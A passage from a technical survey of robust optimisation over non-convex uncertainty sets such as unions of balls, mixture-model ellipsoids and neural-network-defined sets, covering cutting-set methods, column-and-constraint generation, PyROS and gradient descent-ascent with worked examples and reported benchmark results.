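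The solution for the box sends all traffic down one path, while the solution for the union spreads it out. With linear costs, the safety term over a box is a sum over road segments that rises in proportion to the traffic on each, so splitting the traffic brings no benefit. Over balls, the safety term is q‖x‖, which splitting can reduce. If four separate paths have the same number of segments, sending a quarter of the traffic down each gives half the ‖x‖ of using a single path.

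Both costs are linear, so by the hull theorem the convex hull of the balls would give the same objectives. The improvement comes from the set extending less far in the directions that increase cost, not from the gaps between the balls.

A planner may also want to see which scenarios she is protecting against. Patel and colleagues sample points uniformly from the union, group them by connected region, and use clustering to pick a few representatives from each. In Manhattan, one representative had the heaviest rain along the northeast of the island and another had it in the west.

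The paper, which appeared at AISTATS in 2024, listed robust control and uncertain functions as next steps, and later work has taken up both. Patel, Rayan and Tewari (2024), in *Conformal Robust Control of Linear Systems*, used one calibrated ball around a single prediction instead of a union. The unknown there is a matrix that governs how a machine moves, and the controller has to keep the machine stable for every matrix in U. *Distribution-Free Robust Predict-Then-Optimize in Function Spaces* (2026) treats uncertain quantities that are whole functions. The union of balls has since been used mainly as a baseline, as in the 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues.

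### Ellipsoids from mixture models

A union of ellipsoids suits data with several clusters of different shapes, and it doesn't need a context-aware generative model. According to *Maximizing information from chemical engineering data sets* (2022), Campbell and How built such unions from Dirichlet process mixture models in 2015, and Ning and You used the same models to build sets with flat faces.

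An ordinary mixture model treats the data as draws from a fixed number of bell-shaped components, each with its own mean, covariance and weight. A Dirichlet process mixture does not fix this number in advance. *Data-Driven Stochastic Robust Optimization* (2017) describes such a model with infinitely many components, whose weights come from breaking a stick of length 1. The first component takes a random fraction of the stick, and each later one takes a random fraction of what remains. The fractions follow a Beta(1,α) distribution, so with α = 1 each break takes half of the remainder on average, and the expected remainder after five breaks is about 3%. After the model is fitted to the data, each component with enough weight to matter gives an ellipsoid from its mean and covariance.

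The fitted model describes how the data cluster but does not guarantee coverage, because real data need not follow bell-shaped components. The guarantee comes from calibration on held-out data. Let tₖ(u) = (u − cₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (u − cₖ) for each ellipsoid. Hong and colleagues score u by the smallest tₖ(u), so the set of all u with a score of at most s is the union of the K ellipsoids, all scaled by the same s. They use the held-out data to choose s so that, with 95% confidence, the set built from this particular sample covers at least 95% of future cases. This guarantee is stronger than that of ordinary conformal calibration. It holds for independent data with continuously distributed scores and needs at least 59 held-out cases, however many dimensions u has.

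How much smaller a union is than a single set depends on how far apart the clusters are. *Nonparametric Estimation of Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2020) tested a family of sets on three Gaussian mixtures, varying a parameter m from 1, which gives a single ball, to 1,000. The volume tended to fall as m rose. The single ball was much larger than the set for m = 1,000 when the clusters were far apart, but the difference was smaller in another example.

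### When there are too many pieces

K constraints are manageable for tens or hundreds of pieces, but some sets have far more, most often because the problem covers many time periods. Suppose the uncertainty set for each of N periods is a union of K pieces. The set for the whole horizon requires every period's value to lie in its own union, so it is an intersection of N unions. Writing it as a single union takes one piece for each way of choosing a piece in every period, or K^N pieces in total.

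Li and colleagues describe how the number of pieces multiplies across time steps when planning a building's heating and cooling over 12 hours in 30-minute steps. With two pieces per step, the full plan has 2²⁴, or almost 17 million, pieces. Building one set directly for the 24-step sequence avoids this multiplication but leaves far fewer samples. A year of records contains 17,520 half-hour errors in the temperature forecast but only 730 separate 12-hour sequences, each with 24 dimensions.

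They keep the unions for single steps and let the adversary choose the piece. Each piece k is a polytope, written as all v with Dₖv ≤ dₖ. For each period t and piece k, a binary variable δₜₖ is 1 if the adversary uses that piece in that period. The set for the whole horizon then consists of all u = (u₁, …, u_N) with

Σₖ δₜₖ Dₖuₜ ≤ Σₖ δₜₖ dₖ and Σₖ δₜₖ = 1 for every t.

In the building example, 48 binary variables replace 17 million pieces. For a two-stage problem with a linear recourse that the planner chooses after seeing u, solving one mixed-integer linear programme finds the worst case over all the pieces. Li and colleagues use this programme as the worst-case solver in a method that adds scenarios one at a time. The answer is exact if the solver finishes, but the running time can still grow exponentially with N.

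Some problems over N periods, with K pieces per period, don't need K^N constraints. If the cost is a sum of terms that each depend on one period's u, the adversary can choose the worst piece in each period separately, so N·K constraints and one extra variable per period are enough. A one-stage linear cost always has this form. The K^N combinations are needed only when periods interact, for example through the heat that a building stores.

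The combined set has lower coverage than the set for each period. If 24 independent periods each have 95% coverage, all 24 values lie in their sets only 29% of the time. For 95% coverage over the whole horizon, each period needs about 99.8%.

Intersections of unions also arise in a single period, for example when two data sources each give a union and the planner trusts both. If each union has K ellipsoids, there can be up to K² overlaps, one for each pair. The overlaps are no longer ellipsoids, so the S-lemma no longer gives an exact answer for a quadratic cost, but the worst case of a linear cost is still easy to compute on each overlap.

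Sets learned by neural networks can have too many pieces to list. In the set of Goerigk and Kurtz, each pattern of active and inactive neurons can give a piece, so fifty neurons allow up to about 10¹⁵ pieces. They prove that finding the worst case over such a set is strongly NP-hard in general, even for a linear cost. Like Li and colleagues, they avoid listing the pieces by using binary variables, which here encode whether each neuron is active.

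## Adding worst cases one at a time

The planner can minimise φ(x) directly when it has a formula or a dual. Cutting-set methods, also called scenario generation, handle cases where this fails because U has too many pieces to list, or because an algorithm can compute φ(x) for one decision at a time but gives no formula in x. They need only a worst-case solver, which takes a fixed decision and returns the u in U with the highest cost.

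1. Start a list with one or more scenarios from U.
2. Find the decision that is best when only the listed scenarios count. This is the scenario problem: minimise s over x and s, subject to f(x,u) ≤ s for every u on the list.
3. Find the worst u in U for that decision and add it to the list.
4. Repeat until the new scenario costs at most ε more than s, where ε is the gap the planner accepts.

Mutapcic and Boyd, in *Cutting-Set Methods for Robust Convex Optimization with Pessimizing Oracles*, give the general version and trace it to older cutting-plane methods. The name "cutting-set" comes from step 3, where each new scenario cuts away decisions that satisfied all the earlier ones.

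### The two bounds

Every listed scenario belongs to U, so for any x the largest cost on the list is at most φ(x). The optimal value of the scenario problem is therefore a lower bound on min φ(x), the best worst-case cost. An exact worst-case solver computes φ for the current decision, which gives an upper bound because no decision has a worst case below min φ(x). The lower bound never falls as the list grows, but the upper bound can rise or fall from one decision to the next, so the planner keeps the best decision found so far.

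In Example 1, suppose the buyer starts with the single scenario (4,1). The second supplier is cheaper at these prices, so she buys everything there (t = 0) at a cost of 1. The worst prices for that order are (1,5), which raise her cost to 5. With both scenarios included, her costs are 1 + 3t and 5 − 4t. The larger cost is lowest where they cross, at t = 4/7.

| Round | Best t for the list | Lower bound | Upper bound | Worst prices found |
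|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | (1, 5) |
| 2 | 0.571 | 2.714 | 3.429 | (4.8, 1.6) |
| 3 | 0.472 | 3.111 | 3.292 | (1.67, 4.75) |
| 4 | 0.501 | 3.203 | 3.210 | (4.71, 1.71) |

After four rounds the buyer has a decision within 0.007 of the best possible, which is 3.207. The method used the shape of the discs only to find the worst prices.

### A false certificate

Now suppose the worst-case solver searches only the first disc, centred at (4,1). A search that starts there and climbs in small steps would do this, because it can't cross the gap between the discs.

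In round 1 the buyer again chooses t = 0. The worst prices in the first disc are (4,2), so the solver returns a cost of 2. In round 2 the listed costs are 1 + 3t and 2 + 2t, and t = 0 is still best, at a cost of 2. The solver returns (4,2) again. Both bounds are now 2, so the method stops, giving 2 as the upper bound on the cost of buying everything from the second supplier, although the true worst case is 5.

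The lower bound is still correct because (4,1) and (4,2) lie in U. The upper bound is false, but the output doesn't show this. Starting with a scenario from each disc reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. If the list starts with both centres, then with the same faulty solver the buyer chooses t ≈ 0.379 and gets a reported worst case of 2.86, when the true one is 3.59.

Mutapcic and Boyd warn that an approximate solver underestimates the worst case and can end the method too early. They suggest spending the most effort on the final check, which lowers the risk, but a certificate requires a proof that no worse u exists. Branch and bound can supply one because it returns both the worst u it found and a certified upper bound B on φ(x). The planner adds u to the list and uses B as the upper bound. If the solver always brings B to within δ of the cost at u, the method can reduce its own gap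 to δ.

### What the convergence proofs require

Mutapcic and Boyd prove that the method stops after finitely many rounds. Suppose it is still running in round j, and let k be any earlier round. The decision x_k has a worst-case cost more than ε above the lower bound in round j. Its worst scenario u_k is already on the list, so the decision x_j costs no more than that lower bound under u_k. The costs of x_k and x_j under u_k therefore differ by more than ε. If the cost changes at a rate of at most G as x moves, the two decisions are more than ε/G apart. A bounded region can contain only finitely many points with that spacing.

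For n decision variables in a ball of radius R, the printed limit of (RG/ε + 1)ⁿ rounds is slightly wrong, because the proof draws a ball of diameter ε/G around each decision but calculates the volumes as if ε/G were the radius. The corrected limit is (2RG/ε + 1)ⁿ. In Example 1 this gives 442 rounds for a gap of 0.01, and the run above took four. With 50 variables and RG/ε = 100, the limit is about 10¹¹⁵, so the theorem guarantees that the method ends but gives no useful bound on how long it takes.

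Mutapcic and Boyd's tests ended much sooner. In one, the planner sets the weights of 40 antennas to suppress signals from unwanted directions, and each antenna may sit slightly off its planned position. The gain in those directions depends on the positions through sines and cosines, so it is neither convex nor concave in u. Their solver computes the worst gain to within 0.76%, because each antenna's contribution can be maximised separately. The method reached a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ in 20 rounds, and the design was already very good after 10. The weights that are best for the planned positions give a gain of 0.0026 there, but they perform badly after small displacements. The robust weights give a gain of 0.205 at the planned positions and at most 0.212 at any other positions in U.

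The stopping proof doesn't need U to be convex or f to be concave in u. It doesn't need f to be convex in x either. Mutapcic and Boyd assume that only to make the scenario problem easy to solve. But someone still has to solve both problems, and errors in the two have different consequences:

| Scenario problem | Worst-case problem | What the planner knows at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Solved globally | Solved globally | The decision is optimal to within the gap |
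| Solved locally | Solved globally | The worst case of the decision, but not whether a better decision exists |
| Solved globally | Solved locally | A lower bound on the best worst case, but not the worst case of the decision |
| Solved locally | Solved locally | Neither |

The second row describes a safe decision that may be suboptimal. Suppose we minimize (x² − 1)² + 0.3x, with no uncertainty. A local solver may settle at x ≈ 0.96, where the value is 0.29, although the value at x ≈ −1.04 is −0.31. An exact worst-case solver would also return 0.29 for the first point, but this agreement isn't evidence of optimality, because a local solution of the scenario problem doesn't give a lower bound.

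Some convergence theorems make their assumption about the outer problem explicit. *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (2026) treats problems in which the decision affects which probability distributions the planner must guard against. Its cutting-plane algorithm has a non-convex outer problem with products of variables, and the proof of finite convergence assumes a solver that can come within any chosen ε of that problem's global optimum.

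If u appears in the constraints, the current decision may violate some of them until the last round. Mutapcic and Boyd show how to repair it if the constraints are convex in x and the planner knows a safe decision that satisfies them all with some margin. Suppose the current decision violates a constraint by at most 0.02, and the safe one satisfies every constraint with a margin of 0.08. Moving 20% of the way toward the safe decision removes the violation. The cost of the repaired decision is also an upper bound on the best cost, provided that the 0.02 comes from an exact solver.

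### Two-stage problems

In a two-stage problem the planner can respond differently to each u, so the scenario problem needs a separate recourse decision for every listed scenario. The method in *Solving two-stage robust optimization problems using a column-and-constraint generation method* (Zeng and Zhao, 2013) adds a new copy of the recourse variables and their constraints with each scenario. The name refers to columns because each variable in a linear programme is a column of the constraint matrix.

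Suppose a shop orders units at a price of 1 each before it knows demand, which lies in [1,2] or in [5,6]. Each missing unit then costs 3 and each leftover unit costs 2. The shop starts with only a demand of 1 on its list, so it orders one unit at a cost of 1. The worst demand for that order is 6, which raises the cost to 16. The shop adds 6 to the list and plans a response to each demand, getting rid of leftovers if demand is 1 and buying the missing units if it is 6. The best order is now 4 units, which costs 10 in either case. No other possible demand costs more, so the lower and upper bounds meet after two rounds.

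The example ends quickly because the cost is convex in u, so the worst case is always at an end of an interval. More generally, suppose that U is a union of polytopes, the cost is convex in u, and the worst-case solver always returns a corner. If it returns a corner already on the list, the bounds are equal. The method therefore needs at most one more round than there are corners in total. This argument does not limit how fast the cost can change with x, but it requires exact solutions to both problems.

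Older methods, named after Benders, add only a linear inequality on the recourse cost in each round. An earlier version of Zeng and Zhao's paper, *Solving Two-stage Robust Optimization Problems by A Constraint-and-Column Generation Method*, reports that their method was an order of magnitude faster on a problem of locating facilities and shipping goods. *On the Convergence of Column-and-Constraint Generation Algorithms in Two-Stage Robust Optimization* extends the theory beyond linear recourse, under regularity conditions on the cost, the set of possible recourse decisions and the worst-case value.

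The copies make the scenario problem larger in every round. Lefebvre, Schmidt and Thürauf (2023), in *Column Generation in Column-and-Constraint Generation for Adjustable Robust Optimization*, note that the method scales well with continuous recourse, but that integer recourse quickly makes these problems too hard to solve globally in reasonable time. Several papers reduce the work:

- Tsang, Shehadeh and Curtis (2022), in *An inexact column-and-constraint generation method to solve two-stage robust optimization problems*, allow inexact solutions of the scenario problem. They control the errors with a backtracking step and still prove finite convergence.
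- *A fast approximate column-and-constraint generation method* (2025) treats finite uncertainty sets. It uses bounds on the recourse cost to find a promising next scenario faster.
- Dumouchelle, Julien and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Two-Stage Robust Integer Optimization*, train a neural network to predict the recourse cost and whether any recourse exists, and use it in both problems. On large knapsack instances this cut running time by a factor of 100.

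The third approach does not use an exact worst-case solver. Dumouchelle and colleagues prove that the loss is at most proportional to the neural network's prediction error if every first-stage decision leaves some feasible recourse for every u. Their larger facility-location problems don't meet this condition, and the decisions for those problems were feasible only 89% of the time. Extra cuts raised this to 98%.

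### A neural network as the uncertainty set

Goerigk and Kurtz use scenario generation for the sets described in the first section, which contain every u whose network output lies within a distance R of a centre. They train the network so that its outputs for past cases lie close to the centre, and set R to a quantile of these distances. They fix the centre before training because training could otherwise set all the weights and the centre to zero, and U would then contain every possible value.

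The set in Example 2 has this form. It can be described by a network with two neurons, one that outputs u when u is positive and 0 otherwise, and another that does the same for −u. The network outputs their sum, |u|. This output is within 0.5 of the centre 1.5 when 1 ≤ |u| ≤ 2, so the set is [−2,−1] ∪ [1,2]. Only the first neuron is active on [1,2], and only the second is active on [−2,−1].

The proof for general networks follows the same steps. Choosing a linear segment of the activation function for each neuron gives what Goerigk and Kurtz call an activation pattern. The values of u that produce a given pattern are defined by linear inequalities, so they form a polyhedron. On that polyhedron the whole network is a linear function plus a constant, so the values of u whose output lies within R of the centre form one convex piece, which may be empty. The networks in their experiments have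 100 neurons that are either on or off, which allows up to about 10³⁰ patterns, although many match no value of u.

To find the worst case without listing the patterns, Goerigk and Kurtz let an integer-programming solver choose the pattern. For the two-neuron network, write a and b for the outputs of the neurons and let δ be 0 or 1. The set is then

u = a − b, 0 ≤ a ≤ 2δ, 0 ≤ b ≤ 2(1−δ), 1 ≤ a + b ≤ 2.

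With δ = 1 this gives [1,2], and with δ = 0 it gives [−2,−1]. If δ could be ½, then a = b = ½ would satisfy every condition and u = 0 would enter the set, so the solver has to branch on δ to keep the gap between the two intervals. The general formulation has a binary variable for each segment of each neuron. With the Euclidean distance, the problem is a mixed-integer programme with one convex quadratic constraint. With the sum of absolute differences, it is a mixed-integer linear programme. A solver such as Gurobi can solve either to proven optimality, which makes the method exact.

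### Why the worst case is hard to find

Goerigk and Kurtz prove that the problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning it stays NP-hard even when all its numbers are small. They start from the 3-partition problem, which asks whether 3m numbers with a total of mB can be split into m groups of three that each add up to B.

They first show that a one-layer network can describe the set of all 0–1 vectors that satisfy a list of linear equations. The network uses a zigzag activation function that equals zero only at 0 and 1. With R = 0, the set contains exactly those u for which every neuron outputs zero. One group of neurons forces each coordinate to be 0 or 1, and a second group uses the same function to enforce the equations.

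The next step is to write 3-partition as such a set, with one extra 0–1 coordinate y. If y = 1, the equations have a trivial solution in which every group is empty. If y = 0, only a valid partition satisfies them. The adversary maximises −y, so the worst-case cost is 0 if a partition exists and −1 if not. A fast algorithm for finding the worst case would therefore solve 3-partition.

The zigzag function is unusual, but four ordinary on–off neurons can reproduce it, so the result also covers standard networks with an extra layer. The result concerns the hardest networks anyone could construct, and a trained network may be easier.

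### The faster variant

In their experiments, Goerigk and Kurtz pass every training case through the network, record its activation pattern, and solve one convex problem for each pattern that occurs, instead of solving the mixed-integer programme. There are at most as many of these patterns as training cases, and in practice far fewer. The convex problems can be solved in parallel.

The drawback is that some pieces of U may contain no training case. If every past value of u in Example 2 was positive, the variant searches only [1,2], where the best decision is x = −0.5 with a worst case of −1.25. That decision's worst case over all of U is −0.25, at u = −1, so this is the same kind of false certificate as in Example 1. Goerigk and Kurtz mention the extreme case in which R is so small that U contains no training data at all.

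A planner can avoid the problem by changing the set instead of the solver, defining U as the union of the pieces whose patterns occur in the training data. She then chooses R by calibrating this smaller set on held-out cases, where a case with a new pattern gets an infinite score. If there are few enough of these, R is finite and the set has the usual coverage guarantee. The fast search is exact for this same set.

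### Experiments on random data and Chicago traffic

In the first experiment, the cost is u·x, where x has N coordinates that lie between −1 and 1 and sum to N/2. Goerigk and Kurtz drew data from one Gaussian distribution, a mixture of two, or a polytope, and replaced 5% of the training cases with outliers. They compared their set with a polytope built by an earlier method, kernel-based support vector clustering. They sized both sets to contain about 90% of the training data. The table shows averages over ten data sets, each with 1,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases. The solution times exclude training, which took less than half a minute.

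| Data | N | Time, network | Time, kernel | Average cost, network | Average cost, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 10 | 34 s | 0.3 s | 410 | 536 |
| Gaussian | 40 | 597 s | 3.8 s | 1,915 | 2,875 |
| Mixture | 10 | 88 s | 0.3 s | 643 | 667 |
| Mixture | 40 | 1,117 s | 3.9 s | 2,380 | 2,875 |
| Polytope | 10 | 47 s | 0.3 s | 518 | 693 |
| Polytope | 40 | 731 s | 3.9 s | 2,079 | 2,925 |

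The kernel method's average cost was 4% to 55% higher than the network set's in all 27 combinations of data type, dimension and sample size. However, the kernel method was more than 100 times faster in most settings, because it solves a single linear programme.

The gains were smallest on the mixture data, where the true distribution has two clusters. The cost is linear, so by the hull theorem the gaps in U can't change the worst-case cost, even when the data are clustered. Goerigk and Kurtz expect larger gains in two-stage problems. The kernel method was also a weak competitor. In a second test, with the uncertainty in a constraint, its smallest set gave safer and lower-cost decisions than its larger sets.

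The traffic experiment uses travel times from a live data feed in Chicago, recorded from March to May 2017. The task is to find the path with the lowest worst-case travel time across the city centre, a network of 165 junctions and 189 road segments. Goerigk and Kurtz used 570 weekend observations to build the uncertainty sets and 571 to test the paths, for ten pairs of start and end points. They restricted the study to the city centre and to weekends because the kernel method didn't finish in reasonable time on the larger data set.

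The network paths took 795 seconds on average and the kernel paths 1,498. The network path was clearly better than the kernel path on five of the ten routes. Results on the other five were mixed, with the kernel path having the better average and 95% quantile on two and the network path on three.

Goerigk and Kurtz also tried the simplest possible set, the list of all 570 observations, which took 4.4 seconds. It did well overall, clearly beating both learned sets on one route but doing worse than the network on at least two others. So on fairly clean data, the network had a small advantage over the list and took about 180 times as much computation.

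### PyROS

Sherman, Isenberg and colleagues (2026), in *PyROS*, describe free software that automates a cutting-set method for problems that may be non-convex in both x and u. PyROS is part of Pyomo, a Python package for writing optimisation models. The user supplies a model without uncertainty, specifies which parameters are uncertain, and chooses an uncertainty set. PyROS then builds the scenario problem and one worst-case problem for each constraint. In two-stage problems, the user must also choose whether the recourse is constant, linear or quadratic in u.

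The user also provides a local and a global solver for the subproblems. In each round, PyROS first runs the local solver on every worst-case problem. If it finds a violated constraint, PyROS adds the scenario to the list, even if a worse one exists. PyROS runs the global solver on all the worst-case problems only when the local solver finds no violation. In many practical problems, the slower global solver is therefore needed only in the last round, where it provides the certificate.

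PyROS returns "robust feasible" if the global solver finds no violation above a small tolerance. It returns "robust optimal" only if the user has also set it to minimise the worst-case cost and to solve the scenario problems globally. By default, it minimises the cost for the expected value of u and solves the scenario problems locally. The user can also switch off the global worst-case check, and PyROS then warns that it can't certify the decision.

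Users can define their own sets, including non-convex ones, by supplying the constraints, a range for each uncertain number, and tests of whether the set is empty, whether it is bounded and whether it contains a given point. A union of balls could be defined this way, but the certificate would then depend on the global solver's ability to search all the balls.

Sherman and colleagues tested PyROS on 8,591 problems derived from ten small models, with at most five uncertain numbers and a limit of 400 seconds per problem. PyROS solved 82.2% of them, including the 3.1% it proved to have no robust solution. In 605 problems the uncertainty set was a single point, so there was no uncertainty. Without these, the success rate was 80.8%.

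| Uncertainty set | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Finite list of scenarios | 1,452 | 99% |
| Box | 1,815 | 91% |
| Box with a limit on the total deviation | 726 | 85% |
| Limits on the total deviation of groups | 847 | 82% |
| Simplex | 484 | 81% |
| Combinations of a few shared factors | 1,815 | 71% |
| Ellipsoid | 968 | 68% |
| Overlap of a box and a ball | 484 | 66% |

The only non-convex sets in the benchmark are the finite lists, which are the easiest to search, so the figures don't show how PyROS performs on unions or sets with holes. Sherman and colleagues attribute the low rates for ellipsoids and overlaps to their curved boundaries, which make the worst-case problems harder.

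Of the solved problems that had a robust solution, 61% took at most three rounds and 88% took less than 10 seconds. The size of the model mattered less than its structure. The lowest success rate, 63%, was for a model with only 12 variables, where solving a single worst-case problem often took all the available time. For two of the larger models, Sherman and colleagues solved the scenario problems only locally, so PyROS could certify those decisions as safe but not as optimal. Among problems with recourse, the success rate was 94% when the recourse was constant and 73% when it was quadratic in u.

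### Branching on the decision

When the cost is non-convex in x, PyROS may spend a long time finding the global optimum of a scenario problem that the next scenario then rules out. *Global and Robust Optimisation for Non-Convex Quadratic Programs* (Marousi and Charitopoulos, 2025) combines the search for the global optimum with the search for new scenarios. It uses a spatial branch and bound, which divides the region of allowed decisions into smaller and smaller parts.

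1. A local solver looks for a good decision against the current list of scenarios.
2. If the result is at least as good as the best decision so far, the worst-case solver tests it. The method adds any violating scenario to the list and repeats the local search until the decision passes.
3. The method replaces each product of two decision variables with a new variable and linear bounds on it. This gives a convex problem, whose solution is a lower bound for the part.
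4. If the lower bound shows that the part can't contain a better decision, the method discards it. Otherwise it divides the part in two.

A scenario found in one part applies in all the others. The local solver only proposes decisions. The lower bounds prove optimality and the worst-case solver proves safety, so the local solver's errors can't produce a false certificate. Marousi and Charitopoulos prove that the method ends after finitely many steps. Their argument shows that the bounds converge as the parts shrink, so it supports this claim for a positive tolerance.

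They illustrate the method on a problem with two decision variables and u between 2 and 6. In the first two parts, the local solver returned a useless decision with a cost of 0. In the third, it found a decision with a cost of −0.45 for the expected value u = 4. The test showed that this decision breaks a constraint when u = 6, and adding that scenario to the list raised the cost to −0.36. The lower bounds for the remaining parts later proved this optimal.

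The main tests are ten pooling problems, in which a refinery blends raw materials of uncertain quality into products that must meet quality limits. Each was run with uncertainty sets of six sizes and three shapes, with a one-hour limit. The table shows the share of the 60 problems of each shape that each method solved. The dual method rewrites the robust problem as a single non-convex minimisation and solves it with Gurobi, which PyROS also used for its subproblems.

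| Set | Branching with scenarios | PyROS | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ellipsoid | 92% | 90% | 92% |
| Polytope | 100% | 40% | 100% |

The new method clearly beat PyROS on polytopes. On one of the larger box problems, it took 30 seconds and PyROS took 206. One reason is that it adds every violating scenario it finds, while PyROS adds one per round. But the dual method solved just as many problems as the new method, and took 0.3 seconds on that box problem. It solved every box problem and 80% of the others in under a second. For convex sets and constraints linear in u, these results favour the dual method.

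Marousi and Charitopoulos assume that U is convex and that the constraints are concave in u, so their problems are non-convex only in the decision. Both assumptions make the worst-case problem exactly solvable, and the steps above use U only in that problem. For a union of balls, the planner could instead use a worst-case solver that searches each ball and returns the worst u overall. If the search within each ball is exact, the guarantee still holds, even for costs that are curved in u and for which the convex hull would give the wrong answer.

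## Searching for worst cases by gradient steps

The certificates in the previous section come from solvers that search all of U. When a neural network defines U and the cost comes from an optimisation problem, one exact search can take many minutes. Gradient methods replace this search with gradient ascent on the cost, which is fast and needs little problem structure but can stop at a local maximum that is not the worst case.

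Projected gradient ascent keeps x fixed, starts from some u in U and repeats

u ← P(u + η∇ᵤf(x,u)).

Here ∇ᵤf is the gradient of the cost in u, η is the step size, and P replaces a point outside U with the nearest point in U. For a union of balls, P finds the nearest point in each ball and keeps the closest one.

In the first section, a search in Example 2 with x = 1 climbed from u = −1.5 and got stuck at −1, the edge of the gap. This happens with small steps such as η = 0.1, because P keeps returning the search to −1. With η = 0.4, the first step lands at 0.1, whose nearest point in U is 1, and the search finds the true worst case. The step size alone determines which answer the planner gets, and she can't tell from the output whether it is correct.

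### Moving both variables at once

Descent-ascent saves more work by moving x as well, without waiting for the climb in u to finish:

x ← x − ηₓ∇ₓf(x,u) and u ← P(u + ηᵤ∇ᵤf(x,u)).

In Example 2, the gradients in x and u are 2x + u and x − 2u. The search starts at the best decision, x = 0, and one of its two worst cases, u = 1, with both step sizes set to 0.1. The gradient in u points into the gap, so P keeps returning u to 1, and x moves as if u = 1 were the only scenario.

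| Steps | x | Cost at (x, u) | True worst case φ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.10 | −1.09 | −0.89 |
| 5 | −0.34 | −1.22 | −0.55 |
| 20 | −0.49 | −1.25 | −0.26 |
| Limit | −0.5 | −1.25 | −0.25 |

The cost the planner watches improves at every step while her decision gets worse. The method settles at x = −0.5 and returns −1.25, the same false result that searching only [1,2] gave in the previous section.

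If f is convex in x, the cost of a settled pair is always a lower bound on min φ(x). Once x has stopped moving, it minimizes the cost for the current u, so the returned cost is the optimal value of a scenario problem with one scenario, and the value of any scenario problem is such a bound. In this example the returned cost is the max-min value, which the planner could guarantee only if the adversary moved first.

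### Stationary points and local min-max points

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, distinguish the kinds of solutions that such a method might reach. The table shows the main definitions applied to Example 2.

| Notion | What it requires of the pair (x*, u*) | Pairs in Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Global min-max point | u* is the worst case for x*, and x* minimises φ | (0, 1) and (0, −1) |
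| Saddle point | Neither player gains by any change | None |
| Local saddle point | Neither player gains by a small change | (−0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) |
| Local min-max point | The adversary can't gain by a small change, and the planner can't gain by one if the adversary may adjust slightly in reply | (−0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) |
| Stationary point | No small allowed step helps either player, judging by the gradients alone | (−0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) |

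A global min-max point always exists if f is continuous and both sets are closed and bounded. Saddle points may not exist even locally, and Jin and colleagues give the cost sin(x + u) as an example. They propose the local min-max point because it accounts for the order of moves. For the cost −x² + 5xu − u², the pair (0,0) is not a local saddle point, since the planner could lower the cost to −x² by moving x if u stayed at 0. But the adversary can reply with u = x, which raises the cost to 3x², so (0,0) is a local min-max point.

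Jin and colleagues prove that, when the ascent steps are far larger than the descent steps, the stable end points of descent-ascent are the local min-max points, apart from some degenerate cases. This guarantee is only local. In Example 2, the adversary may make only small changes, which can't cross the gap, so (−0.5, 1) passes every local test. The global min-max point (0, 1) fails them because the cost there has a slope of 1 in x, which is why the run in the table left it.

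Recent papers also distinguish two kinds of stationarity. *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (2026) calls a pair game-stationary if neither player has a useful first-order step, and a decision optimisation-stationary if a smoothed version of φ is nearly flat there. The pair (−0.5, 1) is game-stationary, but φ has a slope of −2 at x = −0.5, so that decision is not optimisation-stationary. To interpret a claim that a method "converges to a stationary point", a planner needs to know which kind the theorem concerns.

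### Conditions for convergence

The theory is strongest when f is convex in x and concave in u and both sets are convex and bounded. Descent-ascent, with step sizes that are equal for x and u and shrink over time, then finds a saddle point to within ε in about 1/ε² steps, provided the planner averages the pairs it visits. The last pair can be far from the saddle point. For the cost xu, whose saddle point is (0,0), each step of size η multiplies the distance from the saddle point by √(1+η²), so the pairs spiral outwards until they hit the edge of a set.

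*Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) drops the assumption that the cost is convex in x. It still requires the cost to be concave in u and U to be convex and bounded. The method makes ηₓ much smaller than ηᵤ, so the adversary stays close enough to the worst case for the slow steps in x to reduce φ. It finds an optimisation-stationary point in about 1/ε² steps if the cost is strongly concave in u, and in about 1/ε⁶ steps if it is merely concave.

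Some theorems replace concavity with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. It requires a number μ > 0 such that

‖∇ᵤf(x,u)‖² ≥ 2μ(φ(x) − f(x,u))

for every x and u. Where the gradient is zero, the right-hand side must be zero too, so every flat point is a global worst case. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (2026) points out that Lu and Wang need a condition of this kind only near the best u, but that their guarantee then fails to cover arbitrary starting points. Nor does the condition settle the behaviour of the plain method, as the title of *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* (2026) states.

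Another way to obtain concavity is to penalize the adversary for moving the data. In *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025) let the adversary shift each data point, and subtract the squared distance divided by 2γ from the loss. If the loss has upward curvature of at most ρ and γ is below 1/ρ, the penalized loss is concave and each point has a single worst shift. A larger γ allows larger shifts. Under further conditions the method still converges in about 1/ε² steps, but possibly only to a local stationary point.

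Example 2 meets none of these conditions, even though its cost is concave in u, because the search can stop at the edge of the gap. *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex–Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (Peng, Chen and Johansson, 2025) likewise limits the usual convergence results for stationary points to convex sets. When the set is a union of balls and the cost is concave in u, the theory applies again if the planner runs gradient ascent separately in each ball, as Patel and colleagues do.

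### How hard a local solution is to find

For ordinary minimisation, gradient descent finds an approximately stationary point in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with 1/ε. But for min-max problems, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) proved in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* that deciding whether even an approximate saddle point exists is NP-hard. At an approximate local saddle point, neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ. Such points always exist if δ is small enough compared with √ε, but the paper shows that finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, such as finding a Nash equilibrium, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for its hardest members.

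Their proof relied on constraints that link x and u, but in a robust problem U usually doesn't depend on x. The question for separate constraints stayed open until 2026, when several results settled most of it.

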